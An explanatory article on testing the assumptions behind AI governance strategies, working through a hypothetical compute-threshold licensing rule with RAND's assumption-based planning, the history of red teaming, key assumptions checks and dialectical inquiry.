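# Methods for testing the assumptions behind strategic decisions in AI governance programmes

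## What does it mean to test a strategic assumption?

An AI governance programme is an organised effort by a government, company or other body to steer how people build or use artificial intelligence, with a stated aim and chosen measures. The European Union's AI Act, which places legal duties on the makers of large AI models, is one example, and a bank's policy on which loan decisions its staff may hand to a model is another. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) notes that such efforts range from single organisations through national policy to international institutions. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) uses "governance" more narrowly, to mean the policies and processes by which organisations manage AI responsibly, and treats regulation as separate. The wider sense is useful because a law and a company policy can fail in the same way, when people carry out the measures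 faithfully but the world turns out to differ from what the designers assumed.

Testing strategic assumptions means identifying what a strategy's designers assumed and looking for evidence against it before any emerges in practice. Military planners developed much of the practice, and AI policy has adopted it only recently. People can easily confuse it with testing AI models, partly because both are called "red teaming".

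### The basic terms

The Strategy Bridge's *The Strategy Delusion* defines a strategy as a theory of success, meaning an explanation of which actions will lead to which results and why. The Modern War Institute's *Channeling the Legacy of Kennan* puts such a theory in this form: if we take action X, the target will respond with Y because of reason Z, and that response will move conditions towards the goal. With an export control on AI chips, for example, a government withholds the chips (X) and expects a rival country to train weaker models (Y) because the rival cannot find equivalent computing power elsewhere (Z). NDU Press (2020) reports that strategists have no agreed definition of strategy, and that some use the word to mean an idea, some a plan, and some a balance of ends, ways and means. The causal definition is the most useful for testing because it shows which claims about cause and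 effect could be wrong.

A strategic assumption, or premise, is a proposition about the world that must be true for a strategy to achieve its aim. For the export control, one such assumption is that the rival cannot find equivalent computing power elsewhere. The standard treatment comes from a planning method that RAND, a US research institute, developed for the Army around 1990. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. Their definition deliberately leaves out how certain anyone is that the assertion is true. They point out that "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" sounds like a fact but rests on indirect measurement, so a planner should treat it as a judgement. RAND's later book on the method, also called *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002),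 traces many unwelcome surprises to an assumption that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

Three other kinds of checking need separate names, because debates in AI governance often lack clarity over key terms, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* finds. An evaluation measures what an AI model can do or tends to do, as when a laboratory gives a model a set of virology problems and compares its score with that of trained virologists. (*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), uses the word more broadly, to include measurements of the organisation that runs the model.) Security testing is an attempt to defeat the protections around a model, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or the systems it runs in, for example by hiring hackers to try to copy the weights out of a data centre. An audit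 is an independent check of an organisation's conduct or records against stated criteria, as when an outside firm checks whether a developer ran every test that its safety policy promised.

### A licensing rule that fails while every check passes

Suppose a government decides to require developers to get a licence for any AI model they train with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) of computing power. The government wants to prevent anyone from building a dangerously capable model without oversight.

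The licence is invented, but its design is common. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule in which officials compare some quantity with a fixed value and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations used in training. The executive order that President Biden issued in 2023, and President Trump revoked in 2025, used 10^26. Regulators would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that people often discover what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released. By then, someone may have stolen it or used it to do harm. Developers can estimate computing power before training starts, so regulators use it as a proxy for dangerous capabilities.

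Now a large company trains a model using more computing power than the threshold and applies for its licence. Evaluators find that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon. Security testers spend a month trying to steal the weights and fail. Auditors confirm that the company reported its computing power accurately and met every licence condition. A smaller company, using a third of the threshold amount, trains a model that can help someone build a weapon. It needed no licence, so no official looked at it. The rule has failed, and the checks on the large company could not have revealed this, even though all their findings were correct.

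Brundage and colleagues give a training-compute figure as an example of a claim that a third party can verify. Such verification would show the licensing office how much computing power a company used, but not whether 10^26 operations is anywhere near the boundary between safe and dangerous models, which is the assumption the rule depends on. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) says that under a stricter regime, which would prohibit large training runs outright, thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips to train and if models that developers can train below the threshold stay non-dangerous.

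There is good reason to doubt the claim about models below the threshold, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous capability needs 3 × 10^26 operations today, three times the threshold, that requirement would fall to the threshold in a year at the slow rate and in a little over three months at the fast rate. Even if the published range is right, the rule could therefore stay useful for as little as three months or as long as a year, unless officials keep lowering the threshold.

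A developer can also avoid crossing a training-compute threshold by using one of four techniques that *Beyond Training* (2026) takes from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, or giving a finished model unusually large amounts of computing power while it runs. Running a model is called inference, and extra inference adds nothing to the training total. None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* surveys attaches any obligation to it. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's verdict that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

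That verdict may be too strong. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) regards extra inference as a big challenge for thresholds, but observes that returns level off. Someone who gave a model of GPT-4's ability 100,000 times the usual computing power might be unable to use most of it well. Barnett adds that if dangerous amounts of inference need very large clusters, officials may already monitor those clusters. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known defence of the approach, presents thresholds as one tool among many and never as sufficient alone. The premise is therefore an open question on which there is relevant evidence. The licensing rule also rests on other premises, and a planner would need to rank them all.

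### Four objects of test

In *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, Janssen (2026) distinguishes four activities that often go by the same name. The comparison concerns companies deciding whether to adopt AI, so its levels of decision are corporate.

| Kind of test | Object | Question to answer | Level of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | Networks, applications, infrastructure | Can an attacker break in or misuse the systems? | IT security |
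| AI red teaming | A model's outputs, robustness and behaviour under misuse | Can someone get the model to produce unsafe or misaligned outputs? | AI safety and technical teams |
| Governance red teaming | Oversight bodies, controls, lines of accountability | Does oversight still work under adversarial conditions? | Risk or board committee |
| Strategic assumption stress testing | The strategy's intent and the premises that enable it | What must be true for the strategy to succeed, and how good is the evidence for each premise? | Board and executives |

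Governance red teaming is the practice closest to assumption testing, and the licensing rule shows the difference. A governance red team might invent an applicant that splits one training run among three subsidiaries, each below the threshold, to see whether the licensing office notices. That exercise would be valuable, but even if the office caught every such trick, the threshold would still be wrong if dangerous models needed only a third of that amount. In a public programme, the ministers or legislators who chose the threshold can act on that discovery, but the officials who enforce it cannot.

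Janssen similarly contrasts assumption testing with the risk register, the list of dangers and countermeasures that most large organisations keep. When organisations compile a register, they usually take the plan as given and record what might threaten its delivery. They test assumptions earlier, before the plan is approved.

The distinction is sensible, but no data support the claim that organisations do better by acting on it. Janssen presents the scheme, including a six-part procedure built on the same distinction, as a design proposal that nobody has yet tested empirically across organisations. Janssen discloses an affiliation with a consultancy, Apparens. Consultancies sell services such as independent challenge of a board's strategy, so readers have some reason to be cautious about the argument for needing it. The table is useful for sorting the questions, and Janssen's affiliation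 does not affect that use.

### How "red teaming" moved from plans to models

One kind of red team imitates an opponent. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the use of these colours from that game to RAND's Cold War simulations, where a red team played the Soviet Union.

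"Red team" also came to mean a group inside an organisation whose job is to argue with its planners. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), written by advisers to the US Department of Defense, counted surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates and sources of independent judgement all as red teams, because an enterprise sets up each of them to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. One of its examples was a committee chaired by Donald Rumsfeld in 1998, which examined the same ballistic missile data as the intelligence agencies and came to different conclusions about the threat.

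After the planning failures of the Iraq war, the US Army founded a school at Fort Leavenworth to teach the kind of red teaming in which a team challenges its own side's reasoning. According to Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, the school opened in 2004 and closed in 2021 without a designated successor. Gerber, a RAND researcher who served on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013, writes that many commands kept cells that imitate adversaries but gave up the standing teams that questioned their own side's reasoning.

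Cybersecurity had meanwhile adopted the practice of imitating opponents. Majumdar and colleagues date this to the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began sending teams to probe classified systems as an attacker would. The AI field borrowed the term "red teaming" from cybersecurity and changed its meaning again. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to coax eight language models into misbehaving, for instance by confidently giving a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a fake credit card number. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the event encouraged people to equate red teaming with writing clever prompts, which some experts thought closer to stress-testing software than to emulating an attack. Red teaming was still loosely defined when it became part of US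 policy two months after the event. Biden's executive order directed developers of high-risk models to disclose their red-teaming results, as *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) describes.

Majumdar and colleagues regard this as a loss. They say red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, and that it should start before anyone builds anything, by asking whether a problem needs AI at all. The history they give complicates that origin, since the red pieces in Kriegsspiel represented an enemy, not a sceptic on the Prussian staff. But they are right that the term, as used in AI, has largely lost its sense of sceptical questioning.

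The meaning of red-teaming in AI is also unsettled. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that significant questions remain open about what red-teaming is and what role it can play in regulation. CSET (2025) called the definition "fuzzier" than the one in cybersecurity and noted that people often use the term interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means finding out what a system can do. *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports* (Ji and Shea-Blymyer, DEF CON 34) still described inconsistent practice and a lack of scientific grounding.

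The ambiguity of "red teaming" matters for governance because people can mistake a test of a model for a test of a strategy. CSET warns that, even for a model, people tend to take "we red-teamed it" as a guarantee, although red teaming can prove only that a weakness exists, not that there are none. A minister who hears that a licensing programme "includes red teaming" may also assume that someone has challenged the programme's logic, when contractors have only tested a chatbot with hostile prompts.

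### Why strategic assumptions are harder to test

Some strategic assumptions can be tested by ordinary measurement. Suppose a government assumes that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are not dangerous. It could test this by evaluating the most capable existing models below that threshold. Finding one dangerous model would refute the assumption. Finding none would support it only for the models tested, and only to the extent that the evaluations are reliable. The government would need to test again as new models appear.

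Most premises are harder to test, in part because there is only one case. An evaluator can put the same problem to a model a thousand times and count the failures, but a country adopts its licensing rule once, and there is no identical country without the rule to compare it with. Dewar and colleagues concede a related point about their own planning method, that watching one plan unfold cannot prove the method's worth unless a competing plan runs in parallel. The outcome alone is a poor guide, which is why NDU Press lists the habit of judging strategies purely by success or failure among the chief obstacles to evaluating them. Five quiet years after the licensing rule came in might mean that it worked, that nobody had tried to build a dangerous model, or that somebody had built one below the licensing threshold and not yet used it.

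Feedback on strategic assumptions is also slow. Gerber recalls that in 2013 Central Command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team disputed both assumptions. Planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no clear process for building them into formal plans. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. Those outcomes took eight and eleven years, longer than most of the officials involved stay in post.

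The people a strategy is meant to influence can also read it and adapt to it. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that once a metric becomes a target for compliance, people optimise for the metric and neglect the outcome behind it. A threshold on training compute gives every developer a reason to look for capability that does not count towards the total. This weakens both the rule and the evidence for it. Suppose that records from the past ten years show a close relation between training compute and capability. Most of the developers in those records had nothing to gain by staying under a threshold. The relation may weaken once a licence depends on training compute, and older data cannot show by how much. Security testers also face adversaries who adapt, but they can simulate an attack in a week and repeat it.

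Dewar and colleagues allow that an assumption may be a value judgement rather than a prediction. The licensing rule contains at least one assumption of this kind, that lowering the chance of a rare catastrophe is worth delaying useful models and burdening the companies that make them. Researchers can measure how many months a licence takes, or estimate what compliance costs a company with thirty employees. But how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth is a choice, and two people who agree on every measurement can still choose differently. A reviewer can separate that choice from the factual claims and record who made it, so that nobody later mistakes it for a finding.

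## How does assumption-based planning work?

The licensing rule rests on several assumptions, and no licensing office has the staff to investigate them all. Assumption-based planning is a procedure for choosing which ones to worry about and what to do about each. It has five steps: identify the assumptions in a plan, pick out those that are load-bearing and vulnerable, define signposts, define shaping actions, and define hedging actions.

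In 1987 the US Army's Army 21 exercise was planning how the Army would fight thirty years later, mainly by extrapolating current trends. Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed an alternative, which the Army had more reason to want after the Berlin Wall fell two years later. Dewar (2002), in *Assumption-Based Planning and the planning literature*, recalls that RAND compared its approach with other planning methods only when the Army asked RAND to apply it again and write it up. The 1993 report described the method in general terms, and Dewar's 2002 book added lessons from later work for companies, universities and a water district.

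Trend extrapolation usually gives planners a single most likely future. Dewar and colleagues accept planning for that future when it has, say, at least an even chance of happening. In very uncertain times, its chance may be far smaller, and a different future will probably occur. Worst-case planning combines all threats into one scenario, so when one threat recedes, planners can't tell which preparations to drop. Assumption-based planning, the RAND method, instead ties each preparation to a particular assumption.

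### Why the method needs an existing plan

Dewar (2002) warns in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool* that assumption-based planning (ABP) is no use for planning from scratch. The method leaves out the future in which every assumption holds, which is the future most plans are written for. Dewar left this future out deliberately, considering it a distraction from thinking about uncertainty.

It is also practical to wait for a plan because people reveal their assumptions when they make choices. RAND once tried the method on an early version of the Army's plan for modernising its equipment, which ranked everything the Army would want if it had unlimited money. The exercise produced little because the list covered almost any future and so rested on very few assumptions. After the Army cut the list to fit a budget, the plan reflected a much narrower view of what would matter, and Dewar and colleagues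 judged it ready for the method. Similarly, a government that only wants AI to be safe has made few assumptions to test. Once it sets 10^26 operations as the threshold for requiring a licence, it has committed itself to claims that could be wrong.

### Finding the assumptions

*A taxonomy of assumptions* (Dewar, 2002) keeps the 1993 definition of an assumption but replaces "assertion" with "judgment or evaluation". Most plans contain implicit assumptions, which nobody wrote down, as well as explicit ones. To find the implicit ones, planners read the documents, interview the people who wrote them, and look for statements that reflect a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" is useful to examine because the Army could have stressed defence, so it must have believed something about the world that made attack the better option. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" doesn't help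 planners find assumptions, since no army would plan for the opposite.

In *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, Dewar, Isaacson and Leed describe a more mechanical technique. Force XXI was the Army's concept for how it would operate in the early twenty-first century. The main Force XXI document used the word "will" more than 470 times. The RAND team searched for the word, sorted the results into claims about the future and actions the Army planned to take, and tried to join each claim to an action with a "therefore".

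A claim with no matching action usually meant that the Army had not yet made a decision, while an action with no matching claim pointed to an implicit assumption. For instance, the document included a call for better measures against friendly fire but no reason for them. RAND inferred two assumptions, that soldiers would find it harder to tell friend from foe on an emptier battlefield and that the public would tolerate fewer casualties. In all, the team listed 51 explicit assumptions and 21 implicit ones.

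The same technique works on the licensing rule. Suppose the rule forbids developers from releasing a model until evaluators have reported on it. The rule makes sense only if evaluators can finish in the time developers are willing to wait, an assumption its drafters may never have written down.

A plan can also create new assumptions. In *The essence of Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar imagines a company that borrows to rebuild its factory to match a rival, and so comes to depend on stable interest rates for three years. Similarly, the government did not need to assume anything about where AI developers would set up until it proposed a licence that they could avoid by leaving.

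The most common mistake when listing assumptions is to leave out beliefs that everyone in the organisation regards as fact. Dewar and colleagues consider those beliefs the most likely source of serious disruption, and they advise planners to include too many assumptions rather than too few.

### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. The 1993 report called such assumptions "important", which was confusing because many important assumptions are not load-bearing. For example, the Army's concept assumed that it would fight alongside allies, and the Army had spent a great deal on preparing to do so, but it would fight the same way if it had to fight alone. The whole concept did, however, depend on its long-range weapons working.

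Military Strategy Magazine's *Assumptions a fatal oversight* gives a starker contrast between two assumptions, both from the invasion of Iraq. Planners assumed that a force of Iraqi exiles would help to provide security. They were wrong, but the force had fewer than 1,000 exiles, so the error hardly mattered. They also assumed that Iraqi officials and police would stay at their posts. If they left, the coalition would have to fill hundreds of thousands of jobs on which the Iraqi state depended.

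An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the planning horizon, which is the furthest date the plan considers. Without a horizon, every assumption would count as vulnerable, because any of them could eventually become false.

To find plausible events for Army 21, RAND used a Delphi exercise, which collects expert opinion in rounds so that no single person dominates. It told sixteen experts to imagine waking from thirty years' sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions before guessing what the Army was now for. Fourteen finished all three rounds. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible, such as the United Nations acquiring enough military power to enforce its sanctions. RAND compared the questions with the 23 assumptions it had found in the Army's documents and took forward four pairs,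 each made up of an assumption and an event that would break it.

Planners make a mistake when they test an assumption by asking what will happen instead of what could happen. For decades the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Planners could think of several ways for that to end, such as an invasion or a request from the Europeans to leave. The disappearance of the Soviet threat, which did happen, would not have seemed the most plausible, and a planner shortening the list might well have removed it.

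### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

The 1993 report defines a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly indicates that an assumption has become more or less likely to fail. Clear signs are hard to find because they must be both unambiguous and genuine, rather than an opponent's deception. Some of the Army 21 signposts met this standard easily. If another country demonstrated a weapon that could defeat American precision missiles, the Army would know roughly how long it had before that country could field it. Other signposts were less clear. In one imagined future, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and participants in an Army workshop could not name any single event that would show this was happening. The common error is to settle for such vague signs, or to choose good ones and never decide who will watch for them.

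A shaping action is meant to make an assumption more likely to hold (or occasionally to fail, if the planners would prefer that). For the Army's missiles, the main shaping action was research on defeating countermeasures an enemy might build. A hedging action is taken now to limit the damage if the assumption fails anyway. Dewar explains the difference using the example of someone who has a dinner date and an unreliable car. Repairing the car beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

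Hedging takes more work, because planners must imagine in some detail a world in which the assumption has already failed. Dewar and colleagues recommend describing that world in a written scenario. At the Army 21 workshop, participants spent three days on four such worlds. In the scenario where the United Nations had taken over peacekeeping, they redesigned the Army around a small combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for work at home, and a group of full-time soldiers to train the reserves. They worked backwards from that design to identify what the Army should do immediately to keep the option open.

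Planners tend to be too optimistic about shaping, and list actions for things outside their control. Their hedging may also undo their shaping. In RAND's example of meeting a wild animal, standing your ground may prevent an attack, while backing away to get a head start may provoke one. Similarly, a government that publicly prepares for developers to leave the country could encourage them to leave, if the preparations persuade them that it expects them to go.

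### Royal Dutch/Shell and the Soviet gas market

The 1993 report takes its best-known illustration from a book by Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field in the North Atlantic. The investment made sense only if gas prices stayed high. An informal agreement among European countries to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union helped keep prices high. If relations improved, cheap Soviet gas could flood the market.

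Shell's planners wrote a scenario called "The Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union restructured its economy and opened to the West. They reasoned that such a change would need particular people behind it, so they listed possible leaders and economists, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

Shell had also hedged by working to cut the cost of the platform and by declining to buy other oil companies at the high prices its competitors were paying. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

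The signpost in this story was specific enough for any newspaper reader to notice, but the story is weaker as evidence for the method because Shell was not following RAND's five steps. Dewar and colleagues applied their terms to its actions afterwards, and they say they can only presume that Shell responded to the signpost as planned. Some of the terms also fit loosely. They classify Shell's research into a cleaner, more expensive petrol as a shaping action for the assumption that oil prices would stay high. Better petrol does not keep oil prices high, but it helps a company cope when they fall, which makes it a hedge by RAND's own definition.

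### The licensing rule in five steps

The table below applies the method to the licence, with a five-year planning horizon. The signposts and actions are illustrative, and each signpost is listed with the decision it should trigger.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Signpost and decision | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute tracks dangerous capability | Developers find cheaper ways to train | A model trained with less than 8 × 10^26 operations passes a set test for dangerous capability; officials start lowering the threshold | Almost none, since no government can stop researchers finding better methods | Get legal power to lower the threshold without a new law |
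| Developers cannot reach that capability by other routes | They train a small model on a stronger model's outputs, or use more computing power at run time | In quarterly spot checks, a model from below the threshold matches a licensed one on the same test; officials bring in a second trigger | Require licensed developers to limit bulk collection of their models' outputs | Draft the second trigger now, based on test results |
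| The regulator can verify compute use | Developers split runs or under-report | Inspectors miss a practice run that the office has split across several sites; the office stops relying on developers' own figures | Require large data centres to keep metered records | Protect employees who report hidden runs |
| Tests finish before release | Models take longer to test, or developers release them sooner | Two rounds of tests in a row overrun the release date; the office extends the waiting period | Pay for more evaluators and start on partly trained versions | Write terms for a limited release |
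| Developers do not move abroad | Another country offers computing power and no licence | A licensed developer contracts for a cluster abroad that could exceed the threshold; ministers decide whether to license imported models | Negotiate matching thresholds with other governments | Draft a rule for any model sold in the country, wherever its maker trained it |

How load-bearing an assumption is depends partly on how the rule is written. If the licence covers every model sold in the country, a developer gains less by leaving, so the last assumption is less load-bearing. Dewar and colleagues found the same with Force XXI, where the Army's response to an assumption could make that assumption crucial or irrelevant.

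The first two assumptions need attention at once, because there is already evidence against both.

"Training compute tracks dangerous capability" combines two claims. The first is that, among models trained at about the same time with similar methods, those trained with more computing power tend to be more capable. The second is that the amount of computing power needed for a dangerous capability will stay above a fixed number. The licence depends on the second claim, so its threshold can become outdated even if the first claim is true. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, and these count heavily against the second claim.

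The second assumption is false as worded, since *Beyond Training* lists several other routes to greater capability. Fine-tuning is the easiest to quantify. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and then fine-tunes it for a dangerous task. If the fine-tuning takes less than 1% of the original training compute, it adds under 9 × 10^23 operations, and the total stays below 9.1 × 10^25. Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, creates a similar gap if the rule counts only the compute used to train the new model and leaves out what someone else used to train the stronger one.

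It is still unclear how much these routes can improve a model. Returns from extra computing power at run time level off, which suggests that at least one route has limits. A planner should therefore reword the assumption as a claim about degree, for example that no model trained below the threshold can match the dangerous abilities of the best licensed models. The spot checks in the table could test that claim.

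### Choosing a good signpost

The discovery of a dangerous model trained below the threshold would be an obvious but poor signpost for the first assumption. The assumption would already have failed by the time anyone saw such a model, and officials might not learn of it because developers below the threshold have no duty to show them anything.

A useful signpost must be observable, come early enough for people to act, and be tied to a decision. The signpost in the table uses models above the threshold, which the licensing office already sees. Officials can track the least computing power anyone has used to build a dangerous model, which should fall towards the threshold as training methods improve.

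Dewar and colleagues advise planners to estimate how soon an assumption could fail, how well they could foresee the failure, and how long each action would need to take effect. If a warning would leave more than enough time for an action to take effect, planners can wait for it. If it would come too late, they should consider acting straight away. If there would be no warning, they can wait only if they could complete the action quickly after the failure.

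These rules give a number for the licence. Let T be the threshold, f the factor by which the computing power needed for a given capability falls each year, and L the number of years that officials need to lower the threshold. The signpost then has to stand at

S = T × f^L

If lowering the threshold takes six months, L is 0.5. At the slow end of Barnett's range, f is 3 and the signpost should be at about 1.7 × 10^26 operations. At the fast end, f is 60 and it should be at about 7.7 × 10^26, rounded up to 8 × 10^26 in the table. If officials choose the higher figure and progress turns out to be slow, they will get the warning almost two years before the threshold fails and may burden developers sooner than they need to.

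Now suppose that lowering the threshold requires a new law, which takes two years. At the fast rate, the signpost would have to be set at 3,600 times the threshold, which is too far away to be a usable warning, so officials should act now. The hedging action in the first row is therefore more useful than it looks, because the power to change the threshold quickly shortens L and makes the signpost usable.

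Even a well-placed signpost will lag somewhat behind events, because officials can see only the cheapest dangerous model that somebody has built and tested, and a cheaper one may already be possible.

### Where the method is weak

Planners will miss some assumptions however carefully they look, and Dewar and colleagues admit that nobody can know when a list is complete. They recommend repeating the exercise, carrying the list forward each time, and showing the list to people who did not help write it. Dewar suggests introducing it with "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites newcomers to add assumptions that seemed too obvious for the planners to mention.

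The Force XXI study suggests that this advice is sound. RAND's specialists found 21 implicit assumptions and sent the list to Army planners, who proposed about three dozen more. RAND had not confirmed that the concept rested on these additions, so some may have been spurious. But at least two, that the Army could afford Force XXI and that it could substitute technology for people, were fairly obvious. Related techniques, such as strategic assumption surfacing and testing and the key assumptions check, rely more on organised challenge.

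Ranking the assumptions is a matter of judgement. The 1993 report proposes a rough measure of risk, an assumption's importance multiplied by its probability of failing, but both numbers are matters of opinion. Thirty of the 36 Army planning units that received the Force XXI list replied. They disagreed widely about which assumptions were important and which were vulnerable, and many assumptions got at least one vote. They agreed more about the top of the list, where thirteen assumptions stood out, which is some help to a planner with time for only a few. Dewar and colleagues add that planners should not shorten the list on their own, because the organisation's leaders should decide whether to drop an assumption.

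Assumptions can also fail together, which is a more serious weakness, at least for the licence. If a plan has M vulnerable assumptions, there are 2^M − 1 combinations in which at least one fails. Five assumptions give 31 combinations, and the 23 that RAND listed for Army 21 would give more than eight million if all were vulnerable. Dewar and colleagues therefore tell planners to consider each assumption separately, and to study a combination only when someone can show that it needs special treatment.

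This is a reasonable way to save work, but it can make a plan look safer than it is. If each of the five assumptions in the table had a 90% chance of holding for five years, and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. But they are not independent. A much cheaper way to train models would break the first assumption and also make training runs easier to hide or move abroad. The hedges depend on the assumptions too. A rule covering imported models works only if officials can find out how much computing power a foreign developer used, which is a harder version of the third assumption.

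The 1993 report contains the beginnings of a better answer, although it does not present it as one. It notes that a single signpost can warn of several failures, as early signs of a Soviet break-up would have done for plans about nuclear deterrence, military bases and NATO. Planners could therefore start from events and ask which assumptions each event would break. For the licence, that means considering perhaps half a dozen events instead of 31 combinations.

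Finally, an organisation can treat filling in the table as a substitute for thinking. Dewar and colleagues warn that the method "cannot replace creative thinking with formulaic certitude", but the warning does not solve the problem. Iley and Bil, in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, studied the method for use in maintaining systems such as aircraft and power stations, which can stay in service for decades. They object that it has no continuing review once planning ends, and no explicit step for identifying why an assumption might fail. The second objection is mistaken, because the core of step two is finding the events that could break an assumption. The first is partly right, because although RAND expects planners to monitor signposts and return to the list in each planning cycle, none of the five steps requires them to.

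Iley and Bil describe a rival method, critical assumption planning, in which a new business designs tests of its main assumptions and revises its plan according to the results. None of RAND's five steps requires such tests. Planners ask whether an assumption could fail in the future, but they don't have to check whether it is true today. In the licence example, they could write signposts to warn them when developers find a way around the threshold, without noticing that some developers can already do so.

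## How does a red team challenge the premises of a strategy?

Assumption-based planning leaves most of the questioning to an organisation's own planners, who may share the beliefs they need to question. A strategic red team is a group that argues against a strategy's premises and is independent of the strategy's owners. Government manuals for this work include the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) and the *Red Team Handbook* of the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), the US Army's former school at Fort Leavenworth.

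The Army manual lists more than forty tools, many of them for getting a quiet group to talk. The key assumptions check, devil's advocacy and the premortem challenge premises most directly. Dialectical inquiry, which comes from management research, also requires the challengers to produce their own plan.

### The key assumptions check

In a key assumptions check, a team writes down the judgement it wants to examine and lists every premise behind it, stated or unstated. It then removes any that need not be true for the judgement to hold. For each remaining premise, UFMCS has the team record how confident it is in the premise and why, what circumstances would undermine it, and whether it was once true but no longer is. The last question can reveal assumptions that have already failed, which a team using assumption-based planning may miss.

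The UK Ministry of Defence offers a short and a long method for checking assumptions. In the short one, for people under time pressure, reviewers ask how valid each assumption is and what would follow if it were wrong. In the long one, they also ask about the evidence, whether the assumption holds only for a limited time, and how the plan would have to change without it. Reviewers finish by rating each assumption "supported", "caveated" or "unsupported". They monitor or explore the caveated ones, and adjust the plan to limit the damage from the unsupported ones.

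To find unstated assumptions, the ministry tells reviewers to look for phrases such as "typically", "generally" and "experience has shown". These phrases mark claims based on past experience, whereas the word "will", which RAND searched for, marks predictions and promises. Suppose the drafters of the licensing rule wrote that dangerous models generally need very large training runs. A reviewer who noticed the word "generally" would see that the drafters had assumed future models would follow the pattern of past ones.

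When the list is long, UFMCS suggests drawing a line between any two assumptions where one influences the other or depends on it being true. The team then questions the assumption with the most lines first. In the licensing example, that would probably be the claim that training compute tracks dangerous capability, because training methods that need less compute would undermine it and weaken three other assumptions too.

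The drawing partly makes up for RAND's advice to take assumptions one at a time. But it ranks assumptions by how connected they are, which can differ from how much depends on them. For example, the assumption that tests finish before release might have no lines to other assumptions, yet if it failed, officials would have to delay releases or allow untested models out.

### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

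In devil's advocacy, one person argues that an existing plan will fail and explains why. The name comes from an office that Pope Sixtus V introduced in 1587, whose holder argued against candidates for sainthood. The ministry recommends choosing someone who had little part in writing the plan, rotating the job and keeping the criticism impersonal.

An advocate arguing against the licence might say that developers will train models just below the threshold and improve them afterwards. The advocate does not have to suggest a better rule, which makes the technique quick. But planners can then concede every criticism and still keep the plan because nobody has offered an alternative.

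In dialectical inquiry, the challengers must build a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Management researchers Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff developed a well-known form of it, strategic assumption surfacing and testing, in the 1970s. They intended it for problems where competing strategies rest on sharply conflicting assumptions.

The first of the method's four stages is assumption specification, in which planners work back from the strategy to what must be true for it to make sense. For the licence, one such assumption is that the computing power used in training shows which models are dangerous.

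In the dialectic phase, a group reverses each assumption, keeps the plausible reversals and builds the best strategy it can on them. If danger depends mostly on what people do to a model after training, the rival strategy might drop the threshold and require a safety test before anyone releases a model of any size. The two sides then debate, and defenders of the licence could point out that the rival strategy also has premises, such as that nobody will steal or misuse a model before its release.

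During assumption integration, the two sides negotiate assumptions that both can accept and note what they still dispute. They might agree that computing power is the best warning officials can get before training starts, but that it misses some dangerous models. In the last stage, composite strategy creation, they design a plan based on the agreed assumptions. They might keep the licence for large training runs and add a test before release for any smaller model that does well on a cheap screening test.

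Building a rival plan takes more people and time than criticising the original, and the choice of opposing premise can decide the debate in advance. If training compute does not reveal which models are dangerous, the reason could be better training methods, better data or extra computing power at run time. Each reason suggests a different rival plan, and a weak one would make the original look better than it is.

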